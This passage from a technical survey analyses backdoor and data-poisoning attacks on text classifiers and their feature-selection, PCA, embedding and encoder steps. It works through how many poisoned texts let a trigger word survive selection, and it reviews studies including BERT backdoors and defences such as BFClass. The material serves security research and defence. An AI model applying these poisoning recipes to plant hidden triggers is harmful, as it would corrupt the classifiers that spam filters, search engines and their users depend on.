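*Truncated singular value decomposition* is a projection much like principal component analysis, usually without subtracting the averages first. It keeps the directions that account for most of the squared word counts. If "cobalt" appears $c$ times in each of $m$ poisoned reviews, its squared counts add up to $c^2m$. As with variance in principal component analysis, a rough rule is that the word gets its own direction if this total exceeds what the weakest retained direction accounts for. If that threshold is 2,000, one "cobalt" in each of 100 reviews contributes only 100, but five in each contribute 2,500. A word below the cutoff may still slightly affect the projection's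 output, because it appears alongside words that the projection keeps.

Owners often convert the counts to *TF-IDF* values first. This multiplies each count by a factor that is larger for rare words, and usually scales each text's vector to length 1. The scaling limits what the attacker gains from repetition, because each review can contribute at most 1 to the total.

### Selection by chi-square

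Other selection methods look at the labels. The *chi-square* statistic measures how strongly a word's presence is associated with a label. The owner scores every word and keeps either those above a threshold or a fixed number with the highest scores. Suppose a word appears in $A$ positive and $B$ negative texts and is missing from $C$ positive and $D$ negative ones. With $N$ texts in total,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{N(AD - BC)^2}{(A+B)(C+D)(A+C)(B+D)}$$

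With 100 poisoned reviews, "cobalt" appears in 100 positive reviews and no negative ones:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{10{,}100 \times (100 \times 5{,}000)^2}{100 \times 10{,}000 \times 5{,}100 \times 5{,}000} \approx 99$$

Compare a real sentiment word, say "moving", which appears in 600 positive and 300 negative reviews:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{10{,}100 \times (600 \times 4{,}700 - 300 \times 4{,}500)^2}{900 \times 9{,}200 \times 5{,}100 \times 5{,}000} \approx 103$$

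The trigger "cobalt" scores almost as high as "moving", a useful word that appears nine times as often, so a list that includes "moving" will probably include "cobalt" too.

With 10 poisoned reviews, the trigger word "cobalt" scores 9.99. A common threshold is 10.83, which a word unrelated to the labels would exceed about 0.1% of the time. The selection step drops "cobalt" at that threshold, but one more poisoned review raises its score to 10.99, and the step keeps it.

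In a balanced dataset of any size, a new word's score roughly equals the number of poisoned texts. The scores of ordinary words grow with the dataset. If there were 100,000 clean reviews and "moving" were as common as before, it would score about 1,100, while 100 poisoned reviews would still give "cobalt" a score of about 100. If the owner uses a fixed threshold, an attacker therefore needs about 11 poisoned texts, whatever the size of the dataset. If the owner instead keeps the 500 highest-scoring words, the attacker has to poison a roughly constant share of the data.

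A word's score also depends on the balance of the classes. In a spam filter where three quarters of the training mail is spam, a word that appears only in mail labelled "not spam" scores about three points for each email that contains it, so ten poisoned emails give it a score of about 30.

*Mutual information*, another common score, measures how much a word's presence or absence reduces uncertainty about the label, and it favours the trigger more strongly. With 100 poisoned reviews, "cobalt" scores 0.0098 bits and "moving" 0.0075. About 80 would be enough for "cobalt" to overtake "moving". Both scores depend only on how often the word appears under each label, so correctly labelled poison gets a word selected just as effectively as mislabelled poison.

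### Selection with an L1 penalty

With L1 selection, the owner trains a linear model with an L1 penalty and keeps only the words with non-zero weights. For logistic regression, the model minimises

$$\sum_j |w_j| + C\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the score of text $i$, $y_i$ is its label (+1 or −1), and a smaller $C$ means stronger regularisation. If "cobalt" appears once in each of $m$ poisoned reviews, its weight is non-zero only if

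$$C\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1 - p_i) > 1$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that poisoned review $i$ is positive, according to the best model that doesn't use "cobalt". A review with $p_i$ close to 1 adds almost nothing to the sum.

With $C = 0.1$, an attacker needs 12 poisoned reviews to pass L1 selection if they are negative reviews falsely labeled positive and the model gives each a 10% chance of being positive. The attacker needs 101 if the reviews are truly positive and the model gives each a 90% chance. L1 selection is therefore much harder to pass with clean-label poison, while chi-square selection is equally hard to pass with either kind.

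This fits the results of Tian and colleagues on Android apps, where how much of the trigger survived L1 selection depended on which apps were poisoned and how the trigger was split among them. If several new words always appear together, each carries the same information, so using more than one as a separate signal has no benefit under the L1 penalty.

### How much weight a kept trigger gets

If feature selection keeps "cobalt", the reduced data contains the feature that Manoj and Blum's attack requires, one that is zero in every clean text. This holds whether the classifier has 499 other features or 49,999, but the trigger still needs enough weight to change an answer.

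Most linear classifiers use a squared penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$, for the final training. Suppose "cobalt" appears once in each of $m$ poisoned reviews, all of which would score $s$ without it. If we ignore the effect of the poison on other words, the trigger's weight satisfies

$$w = \frac{Cm}{1 + e^{s+w}}$$

A typical negative review might score −2, which means a 12% chance of being positive. The trigger has to add more than 2 to change the answer. The weight depends on $C$ and $m$ only through their product:

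| $C \times m$ | Weight if the poison is negative reviews with false labels ($s = -2$) | Weight if the poison is positive reviews with true labels ($s = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.9 |

With $C = 1$, a common default, the 11 poisoned reviews that get "cobalt" past the chi-square threshold also give it a weight of about 3.0, enough to flip a typical negative review. With $C = 0.01$, even 100 mislabelled reviews, which would easily get the word past selection, would give it a weight of only 0.8, too low to flip that review.

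An attacker can make up for a word's small weight by repeating the word, if the classifier counts repetitions. According to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006), if a word appeared ten times in a message, the spam filter POPFile applied its probability ten times.

TF-IDF scaling makes the attack harder. If "cobalt" has a value of 0.2 in each review instead of 1, the same equation gives the change in the score, but with $Cm$ multiplied by $0.2^2$. With $C = 1$, 100 mislabelled reviews then have the same effect as four would without the scaling. The trigger adds exactly 2 to the score, which brings a typical negative review to the boundary but not past it.

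*Naive Bayes*, a simple classifier long popular for spam, sets each word's weight by comparing how often the word appears in each class, usually after adding one to every count, rather than by adjusting weights to correct errors. With $m$ poisoned reviews and classes of similar size, the trigger's weight is about $\ln(m+1)$, or 2.4 for 10 reviews and 4.6 for 100. Labeling the poisoned reviews correctly doesn't weaken the attack, because their other words don't affect the trigger's weight. But naive Bayes treats every word as independent evidence, which often pushes the scores of long texts far beyond −2, so a single "cobalt" may not be enough to flip the prediction.

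### Triggers made of ordinary words

When the list excludes new words, the attacker has to use words that also appear in clean texts. The table shows what happens to a neutral word, one equally common in both classes, after the attacker adds it to 100 mislabelled reviews. It assumes that $C = 1$ and that, apart from this word, negative reviews score −2 and positive ones 2.

| Clean reviews containing the word, per class | Chi-square score | Weight |
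|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 82 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 8 | 0.7 |

The weight reaches about 2 when poisoned reviews are as numerous as clean negative reviews containing the word. Beyond that point the backdoor works, but the classifier also mislabels clean negative reviews containing the word. Only predictions for reviews with the word can change, so clean accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points if 10 negative reviews contain it and at most 1 point if 100 do. A classifier with a reduced vocabulary can therefore still be vulnerable to a backdoor if it keeps rare words.

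An attacker has much less choice of trigger words when the word list was chosen by chi-square on trusted data, because a neutral word would have scored near zero and been left out. Every word on such a list is already associated with one class, and most are fairly common.

The attacker can also use several words together as the trigger. If five words each gain a weight of 0.5, adding all five to a negative review raises its score by 2.5. A clean review that contains just one of them rises by only 0.5 and usually keeps its correct label. A linear model can learn a trigger made of several common words without a separate feature for the combination, if clean texts rarely contain many of them together.

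The *BITE* attack spreads its signal over many ordinary words and raises their $z$-scores. Chi-square selection ranks words by almost the same quantity, so it should favour those words if the owner runs it on the poisoned texts.

Common words also make weaker triggers for neural networks. Li and colleagues measured the lowest poisoning rate at which a single-word trigger on BERT succeeded more than 90% of the time on IMDb film reviews. It rose almost linearly with the share of reviews that contained the word. They fitted a lower bound,

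$$\text{poisoning rate} \ge 0.15 + 0.092\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of reviews containing the word and both quantities are percentages. In their training set of 42,500 reviews, this means at least 64 poisoned reviews for a new word, about 260 for a word in 5% of reviews and about 2,000 for a word in half of them.

BERT also learned a trigger more easily when it always appeared in the same place. With 0.5% of the reviews poisoned, the trigger "director" succeeded 99.6% of the time at a fixed position and 22.9% at random positions. The trigger's position would make no difference to a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words without regard to their order.

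### Using the same statistic to find the poison

The $z$-score that He and colleagues use to expose planted correlations is closely related to chi-square. For a word that appears in $n$ of $N$ texts,

$$\chi^2 = z^2\,\frac{N}{N-n}$$

An owner who selects words by chi-square has therefore already calculated nearly everything needed to search for triggers. He and colleagues treat a word as suspicious if its $z$-score is about 18 or more standard deviations from the average. They delete every training text in which such a word appears with the label it is associated with. A second filter removes texts with unusual sentence structures in the same way.

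They tested both filters together on BERT with 20% of the training texts poisoned. The rare-word triggers were strings such as "mb" and "cf", and the structural trigger was an uncommon sentence pattern. The table gives attack success, with an unpoisoned model as the baseline.

| Task | Rare words, no filter | Rare words, filtered | Rare words, unpoisoned model | Structure, no filter | Structure, filtered | Structure, unpoisoned model |
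|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| Offensive tweets | 99.9% | 32.8% | 32.6% | 99.9% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| News topics | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |
| Question answering | 100% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 99.1% | 19.1% | 3.9% |

The word filter alone found every text poisoned with rare-word triggers and deleted at most 3.6% of the clean ones. It needs no trained model, so the owner of a word-counting classifier can use it too. Structural triggers were harder to remove. On the news task, the filters caught more than 90% of the poisoned texts, but the remainder, less than 2% of the training data, was enough for the attack to succeed almost every time.

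The high poisoning rate made the rare words easy to find. In a balanced dataset, a word that appears in $n$ texts, all with the same label, has a $z$-score of about $\sqrt{n}$, so a trigger in 6,000 texts scores about 77. In the example with 100 poisoned reviews, "cobalt" scores 9.9 and "moving" scores 9.7, so a filter for extreme scores can't separate them. He and colleagues tested poisoning rates down to 1%, but only with the structural trigger. At 1%, the word filter missed 0.4% of the poison on question answering and 17.1% on film reviews.

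An owner could look at *label purity* instead, which is the share of texts containing a word that have that word's most common label. It is 100% for "cobalt" and 67% for "moving". Li and colleagues plotted purity against frequency and found that rare triggers stand out clearly. Very common words require too much poison. The researchers conclude that the hardest triggers to remove are words of medium frequency at random positions, because many unpoisoned texts contain them too.

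Their defence, *BFClass*, uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has substituted into a text. ELECTRA picks out the word in each training text that looks most out of place. BFClass then keeps only the words picked out often enough under one label to have created a backdoor, according to the lower bound above. Finally, it deletes suspicious texts, which it identifies partly by checking whether removing the word changes the poisoned model's answer.

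Li and colleagues tested BFClass with five trigger words at a time, each found in about 5% of clean texts and added to 1% of the training set. It identified every trigger on three datasets with no false positives and removed at least 95% of the poisoned texts. On IMDb, the attack success rate fell from 94.9% to 16.2%, compared with 17.0% for a model trained only on the clean texts.

Without ELECTRA, the method counted how many texts of one label contained each word. It still found all the triggers, but fewer than 2% of the words it flagged were real triggers, so simple counts are not enough to single out medium-frequency triggers at this poisoning rate. By contrast, He and colleagues' word filter cut attack success to between 5% and 9% whether the trigger words were rare, medium-frequency or common, probably because at 20% poisoning the words' poisoned uses outnumbered their ordinary ones.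 Li and colleagues didn't run their full defence on rare or common triggers, so their claim about medium-frequency words rests on the analysis of trigger design rather than a direct comparison of removal rates.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020) describes a defense for recurrent networks that scores each word by how much it changes the network's internal state, then looks for words that score highly in many texts with the same label. This removed at least 91% of the poisoned texts on four datasets. The owner of a linear classifier can inspect the weights directly. If "cobalt" has a weight of 5, it will probably be near the top of the list of positive words, where it looks out of place. Five common words with slightly raised weights would be much harder to notice.

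### Poisoned spam filters

Early attacks on spam filters show how word counts respond to poisoned mail, although they were not backdoors. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two 2004 tests by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to spam. The share of blocked messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other.

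Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that calculates a spam score for each word. If the word appears in a share $a$ of the spam and a share $b$ of the legitimate mail, its raw score is $a/(a+b)$. SpamBayes then adjusts this for words it has rarely seen:

$$f = \frac{s\,x + n\,\dfrac{a}{a+b}}{s + n}$$

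where $n$ is the number of training emails with the word, $x$ is the score of an unknown word and $s$ determines how quickly the filter moves away from it. A score near 1 indicates spam and a score near 0 legitimate mail.

In their *dictionary attack*, Nelson and colleagues filled spam with many ordinary words. When they used 90,000 words from online discussion groups, poisoning 1% of a training set of 10,000 emails made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. But the attack emails were so long that, at a poisoning rate of 2%, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other emails together.

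The *focused attack* aims to block a specific legitimate email, such as a competitor's bid, by sending spam that contains words the email is likely to use. When the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words correctly and added 300 attack emails to 5,000 others, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. The scores of the guessed words rose sharply, while those of other words fell slightly. This shows that a word-counting filter readily learns planted correlations. But the effect is triggered by words already in the target email, not by anything the attacker adds to a new message.

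Nelson and colleagues assumed that the filter's owner would label every attack email as spam. They mentioned that attack emails labelled as legitimate could help spam reach the inbox, which would be closer to a backdoor, but didn't test this.

Their description of SpamBayes lets us estimate what would happen. For each message, the filter uses at most 150 words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. This feature selection favours triggers. With $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, a new word that appears in a single email labelled as legitimate already scores 0.25, and after 100 such emails it scores 0.005.

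One trigger word still has a limited effect, because SpamBayes counts each word only once per message. By the filter's formula for combining scores, a spam message with 20 words that each score 0.9 would still be classified as spam after gaining up to three new words that each score 0.005. A fourth would change the result to "unsure", and it would take about 30 for the message to be classified as legitimate. This is only a calculation, but it suggests that a backdoor in SpamBayes would need a trigger of many words.

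Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that measures how much each training email harms the filter's accuracy on other emails. It caught every dictionary attack email without flagging any ordinary spam, but it couldn't detect the focused attack, which affects only one future message. It would probably miss a backdoor too, because ordinary test emails don't contain the trigger.

### The closest direct test

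*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (Yavuz and Gursoy, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct test of triggers on a classical text classifier. Yavuz and Gursoy added the phrase "He is a powerful actor" to IMDb reviews and labelled those reviews negative. The attacked models included logistic regression and naive Bayes, which both took their input from Doc2Vec, a method that learns to represent each text as a fixed-length list of numbers. The table gives the share of positive test reviews that each model classified as negative when they contained the phrase.

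| Poisoning rate | Doc2Vec and logistic regression | Doc2Vec and naive Bayes | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 3% | 6% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 42% | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The simpler models were harder to attack, but at 10% poisoning the backdoor in logistic regression worked every time. The results at 1% are a rough control, because they show that the trigger phrase alone doesn't make these models call a review negative. At 10%, clean accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points for BERT, 1.6 for naive Bayes, and 3.7 for logistic regression, a drop that the model's owner might notice.

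Rare words again made better triggers. At a poisoning rate of 5%, Yavuz and Gursoy replaced "powerful" with other adjectives. With "vigorous", which occurs 18 times in the dataset, the attack's success rate was 100% on logistic regression and 97% on naive Bayes. With "strong", which occurs 1,681 times, the rates were 33% and 0%. This agrees with the calculation for ordinary words, in which clean texts containing the trigger weaken its effect.

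Almost all the reported success rates are multiples of 1/33, so the tests probably used only 33 reviews. Small differences between the models therefore mean little. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reducing the text to a short vector. On a dataset of single sentences, the attack on the LSTM failed completely at every poisoning rate up to 15%, although an LSTM processes every word. Doc2Vec also doesn't discard words as a selection step does. Yavuz and Gursoy neither report nor vary the length of the vectors.

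Two other studies are related but don't test trigger-based poisoning. Newell, Potharaju and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practicality of Integrity Attacks on Document-Level Sentiment Analysis*, poisoned sentiment classifiers whose owners first clean the data, label it and extract features. The attacks worked on three datasets, but they aimed to lower accuracy in general. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) compares logistic regression on TF-IDF values with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It covers only attackers who reword their messages after the classifier is trained, which it describes as the most realistic threat to a phishing filter.

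*Efficient Trigger Word Insertion* (2023) optimised the trigger word and chose which texts to poison. With 10 mislabelled examples, it achieved more than 90% success on neural text classifiers, where nothing removed the trigger. In the chi-square example, a new word in 10 poisoned reviews fell just short of the threshold, so selection might stop an attack of this size by removing the trigger before it reaches the classifier.

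### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to plant a trigger in the training data of a word-counting classifier and then vary how many words the classifier keeps. Peinemann and colleagues attacked Spambase using a fixed set of 57 features, whose values they changed directly. Tian and colleagues varied the number of yes-or-no features, to as few as 78, but in a neural network that detected malicious apps.

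The experiment would take little computing time, since these classifiers train in seconds. It could start with public collections of spam and film reviews and keep anywhere from 50 words to the full vocabulary, using each of the reduction steps above. For every setting, the researchers would choose which words to keep once from clean data and once from poisoned data. They would test new, rare and medium-frequency trigger words, and combinations of common ones. They would use between 10 and 1,000 poisoned texts, with correct labels in some runs and incorrect labels in others.

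Experiments should measure separately how often the selection step keeps the trigger word and how often the attack succeeds when it does. Otherwise, a low success rate could mean either that the selection step dropped the word or that the classifier lacked the capacity to learn it. A further test would keep the trigger word regardless of its score. Each result should also be compared with that of an unpoisoned model.

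If the calculations here are right, a new word that stays on the list should work about equally well as a trigger with 50 other words or 50,000, as long as the regularisation and the number of poisoned texts stay the same. Triggers made of ordinary words should become harder to plant as the list shrinks, because the remaining words are more common and more useful for the clean task. If a new word also worked much less well on short lists, even when the researchers forced it onto them, that would be evidence that having fewer features protects a classifier in a way these calculations leave out.

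## When the selection or embedding step learns from poisoned data

A reduction step can keep a trigger out only if the attacker can't influence that step. Chi-square selection on poisoned texts, for example, tends to pick the trigger word. Researchers have also poisoned LASSO, principal component analysis, word embeddings and topic models. Most of these attacks had no trigger, so they show how far an attacker can shift the reduction step, but not whether a backdoor would result.

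### Making LASSO choose the wrong features

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked three methods that select features by fitting a linear model $f(x) = w^Tx + b$. Each method minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac{1}{2}\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The methods differ only in the penalty $\Omega$:

- LASSO uses the L1 penalty, $\sum_j |w_j|$.
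- Ridge regression uses $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$, which shrinks the weights but, unlike the L1 penalty, rarely makes any of them zero.
- The elastic net uses a mixture of the two, in equal parts in these experiments.

An owner who wants exactly $k$ features keeps the $k$ with the largest absolute weights.

The attacker adds an example $x_c$ to the training set and tries to make the model as bad as possible on clean data:

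$$\max_{x_c}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\tfrac{1}{2}\left(f(\hat x_j)-\hat y_j\right)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The sum covers the attacker's $m$ clean examples, but $f$ and $w$ come from training on those examples and $x_c$ together. The attacker calculates how a small change to $x_c$ would alter the weights, moves $x_c$ in the direction that raises the objective, and refits the model. With several poisoned examples, the attacker adjusts one at a time and repeats until the objective stops rising. Unlike a backdoor, which has to preserve clean accuracy, this attack has no trigger and aims to lower that accuracy.

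Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on a detector of malicious PDF files. Its 114 features counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and averaged the results over five such splits. To measure how much the selection changed, they used Kuncheva's stability index. If two sets of $k$ features out of $d$ have $r$ features in common, the index is

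$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

The index equals 1 if the two sets are identical and is about 0 if they overlap no more than two random sets would. For example, two random sets of 30 keywords out of 114 share about 8 on average. If poisoning leaves 19 of the original 30 keywords in the set, the index is 0.5.

Poisoning less than 5% of the training set, about 15 files, brought the index for LASSO close to zero. The index fell about as far for the elastic net, but less for ridge regression. At 20% poisoning, the classification error rose from 2% to 20% for LASSO and slightly less for the other two. Copying random training files and giving them the wrong label did far less damage. The attack worked just as well when Xiao and colleagues designed it on a separate sample of 300 files, so the attacker didn't need the owner's data.

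They suggest that ridge regression is more robust because it spreads its weight over many features, so a single example has less effect on the ranking. LASSO relies on a few features and often has to choose between similar ones, so a small change in the data can change which one it selects. But ridge regression's stability is not much help against a trigger, because it gives some weight to almost every feature and discards the trigger only if the owner also keeps just the top $k$ features.

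Xiao and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that an attacker can disrupt feature selection, but not their stronger conclusion that an attacker can control it almost completely. An index of zero means that the new selection overlaps with the original no more than a random one would, which doesn't show that the attacker chose the new features. They also describe an attack closer to a backdoor, in which the poison forces the selection of features that the attacker can easily change later, but they didn't test it. The nearest test is the Android attack of Tian and colleagues, where L1 selection on poisoned data kept most of a trigger's features.

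### Whether the attacker has seen the training data

In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) compare two attackers to find out how much an attacker gains from seeing the training set. Both know the selection algorithm and the data distribution, and both may add $k$ examples of limited size. The *data-aware* attacker sees the training set before writing these examples, while the *data-oblivious* attacker has to write them before the owner collects it. Neither uses a trigger, and an attack succeeds if it changes which features have non-zero weights in LASSO.

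Deng and colleagues prove that for any $k$ and any two success rates $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$, there is a selection problem where no data-oblivious attacker succeeds with probability above $\varepsilon_1$, but some data-aware attacker succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon_2$. For example, the rates could be 1% and 99%, with both attackers using the same number of poisoned examples.

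LASSO here minimises $\|Y - X\theta\|^2 + 2\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$ and allows only positive weights. For a feature that LASSO has left out, multiply its value in each clean example by the model's error on that example, and call the sum $c_j$. The feature stays out as long as $c_j$ is at most $\lambda$. The attacker adds $k$ examples with a 1 in that feature, zeros elsewhere and the label 1. Each of them adds 1 to the sum, so LASSO selects the feature once

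$$c_j + k > \lambda$$

In any particular training set, a few irrelevant features have a large $c_j$ by chance and need only a small push to be selected. A data-aware attacker can look for them, while a data-oblivious attacker has to guess. Suppose each irrelevant feature has a 0.1% chance of being this close to selection. A guess is then right 0.1% of the time, regardless of the number of features. The data-aware attacker can find a suitable feature 99% of the time when there are 5,000 features but only 5% of the time when there are 50, so the proof relies on having many features.

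The theorem compares success rates for the same number of examples. Deng and colleagues also measured how many examples each attacker needed. On artificial data with 300 rows and 500,000 features, the data-oblivious attacker needed considerably more. We can estimate the gap from the rule above. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, their choice of $\lambda$ comes to about 125, so a random feature needs about 125 poisoned examples. The largest $c_j$ should be around 80, so the best feature needs about 45. With 500 features, the same calculation gives about 86 and 34. Adding features widens the gap in success rates but hardly changes the relative saving in examples.

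The experiments on real data also included attackers who saw only part of the training set. On two medical datasets with thousands of genes and fewer than 200 patients, even an attacker who saw half of the data couldn't tell which gene was closest to being selected. On MNIST, where each pixel was a feature, a much smaller share of the data was enough to help. This may explain why Xiao and colleagues' attacker did so well with a substitute sample. With 300 files and 114 keywords, two samples probably resemble each other much more than two small samples of gene data do.

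An attacker can instead plant a new word as the trigger. If no clean text contains "cobalt", the attacker knows without seeing any data that its $c_j$ is exactly zero, and can count on success with slightly more than $\lambda$ poisoned texts. Keeping the training data secret therefore doesn't prevent "cobalt" from being selected, though it does stop the attacker from finding a feature that needs fewer poisoned texts.

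Deng and colleagues have a second result, for data with only two features. When a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin, a data-aware attacker who adds a share $\varepsilon$ of poisoned examples can raise the error in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while a data-oblivious attacker can raise it only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, 5% poisoning can raise the error by 5 percentage points in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Knowledge of the data can therefore matter a great deal in two dimensions too, though this result again concerns general damage, not a backdoor.

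### Principal components of network traffic

Network operators have used PCA to spot attacks that flood a target with traffic. The detector learns a few directions that describe normal traffic and raises an alarm when a measurement lies too far outside them. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) poisoned such a detector on data from Abilene, an American research network. Each measurement consisted of traffic volumes on 54 links, and the detector kept four directions.

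The attacker sends junk traffic along one route for a week, and the detector learns from that week's data. The following week, the attacker floods the same route. If the junk traffic has tilted the four components towards that route, the detector treats much of the flood as normal. A flood of size $a$ at an angle $\theta$ to the normal directions leaves a remainder of $a\sin\theta$. Reducing the angle from 90° to 30° halves the remainder, so the flood has to be twice as large to set off the alarm.

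In one version of the attack, the junk traffic at each moment is either zero or a fixed amount $c$, with equal probability. This adds $c^2/4$ to the variance along the route, the same amount that a trigger of strength $c$ adds when it is in half of the training examples. A second version adds more junk when traffic is already heavy. It worked better, but the attacker has to observe the traffic first, as a data-aware attacker does.

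Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% extra traffic to the affected links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The attacker can also increase the junk traffic gradually. When traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, a flood had a 50% chance of going unnoticed. Keeping more components didn't help. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) later presented a defence for this kind of detector.

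The attack resembles a backdoor, although the training data has no labels and the attacker adds no separate trigger. The attacker plants a direction in the training data and later exploits the model's response to it. This worked with only 54 input features. In a classifier that uses PCA, the same junk would only let the trigger through to the classifier, by making PCA keep the attacker's direction. The attacker would still have to get the classifier to learn the trigger.

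### Moving words in an embedding

Word embeddings compress a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words into perhaps 100 numbers per word, so that related words end up close together. They usually learn from public text that anyone can add to. GloVe, one popular method, gives each word $u$ a word vector $w_u$ and a context vector $c_u$, and fits them so that

$$w_u \cdot c_v + b_u + b'_v \approx \log C_{uv}$$

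Here $C_{uv}$ measures how often the words $u$ and $v$ appear near each other, and $b_u$ and $b'_v$ adjust for how common each word is. An attacker who adds text changes $C_{uv}$ and so moves the vectors.

*Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) moves a chosen word close to a target word in an embedding by adding text to the training data. Two words end up close if they often appear together or alongside the same other words. The attack first calculates which changes in these co-occurrence counts would bring the two words closest with the least added text. It then writes short word sequences that produce those counts. Some contain just the two words, and others surround the chosen word with ten words that usually accompany the target.

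The experiment used 100 random pairs of fairly common words in embeddings trained on all of English Wikipedia. Without poisoning, the median rank of a word among its target's neighbours was roughly 180,000th. The table gives the results with poisoning.

| Embedding | Numbers per word | Maximum sequences added per pair | Median rank | Pairs in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100 | 1,250 | 2 | 72 |
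| GloVe | 300 | 1,250 | 1 | 87 |
| Skip-gram | 100 | 1,250 | 37 | 35 |
| Skip-gram | 100 | 2,500 | 10 | 49 |

The attack on GloVe worked well with 100-dimensional word vectors and slightly better with 300-dimensional ones. It also worked when the attacker had only a tenth of Wikipedia to plan it with.

One of the applications comes close to a trigger. Recruiters' search engines often expand a query such as "iOS" with neighbouring words from an embedding. The attacker invents a word, poisons the training text so that the word becomes a neighbour of "iOS", and puts it in a résumé, perhaps as a Skype name. With an average of 661 added sequences, the invented word became the nearest neighbour for 94% of the 18 target words. When the search engine added only the nearest neighbour to a one-word query, the résumé's median rank rose from 88th to first. Like a trigger, the invented word has no effect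 until someone adds it to a document, but the system ranks documents rather than classifying them.

Another test used no trigger but is more relevant to classifiers. The attacker poisoned an embedding to move about 65 company names towards place names. The victim then used that embedding, with correct labels, to train a model to recognise company names in tweets. The number of these names that the model recognised as companies fell from 12 to 6, and the number it mistook for places rose from 4 to 19. Its overall accuracy hardly changed. Checking the labels would not have revealed the attack, because the attacker never touched the labelled data.

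The same method could plant a trigger in a sentiment classifier, although Schuster and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose a linear classifier averages the vectors of a review's words, and the attacker has moved the vector for "cobalt" close to the one for "wonderful". The classifier then treats "cobalt" as praise even if every training review is clean. But in a 100-word review, one added word makes up only about 1% of the average, so the attacker would have to repeat it or choose short texts.

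The added sequences are ungrammatical, so a language model that scores how natural a text is could remove 80% of them, along with 20% of the clean corpus. When the attackers built their sequences from phrases already in the corpus, removing 80% of them also removed 70% of the clean text.

### Topic models

A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a list of words with probabilities. A classifier can use the topic shares as its features, which might reduce 20,000 word counts to 50 numbers. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, poisoned the most common model of this type. Their attacker looks for the smallest change to the training texts that makes the model produce chosen topics. This is a nested optimisation problem, because each candidate change requires a new estimate of the topics. The attack has no trigger and changes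 the topics for every document, which a backdoor would have to avoid.

Fitting the topics on trusted texts would prevent this, but an attacker can still edit the documents that the finished model reads, which requires no poisoned training data. In *EvaLDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020) replaced 1% of the words in research papers with similar words. On average, this moved a chosen topic from tenth to about seventh in a paper's topic ranking.

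### Pre-trained text encoders

Many current pipelines use a downloaded neural network, called an encoder, to turn a whole text into a few hundred numbers. They leave the encoder unchanged, or *frozen*, and train a small classifier on its output. If the encoder contains a backdoor, every classifier built on it may inherit that backdoor.

There is still little research on selection or embedding steps that learn from poisoned data. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) describes backdoor research on embedding models as at an early stage. The evidence is stronger for CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) reports that very small amounts of poisoned data can link an image trigger to a concept the attacker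 chooses, and that developers typically use CLIP without updating its weights. Text triggers for CLIP are newer, and *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) built its own baseline because it found no earlier method to compare against.

Other work suggests that text encoders can carry a trigger. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025), training only the word-embedding layer of a language model on data with 10% poison was enough to separate poisoned sentences from clean ones. *MemPoison* (2026) found that texts with its trigger lay close together in the output of MiniLM, a widely used encoder. A classifier trained on such output could learn to recognise this cluster, even if nobody had tampered with the encoder. But an encoder may not pass on every backdoor. In speech models, *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) found that how a backdoor spread depended on the component and the task.

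### Choosing data for the reduction step

Fitting the reduction step on trusted data and then freezing it limits the attacker to words already on the list or to directions that PCA retained. The classifier still trains on poisoned data, so a trigger that survives the reduction step can still create a backdoor. Trusted data also becomes outdated. A spam filter with a two-year-old word list misses the vocabulary of new scams, so its owner will eventually want to update the list.

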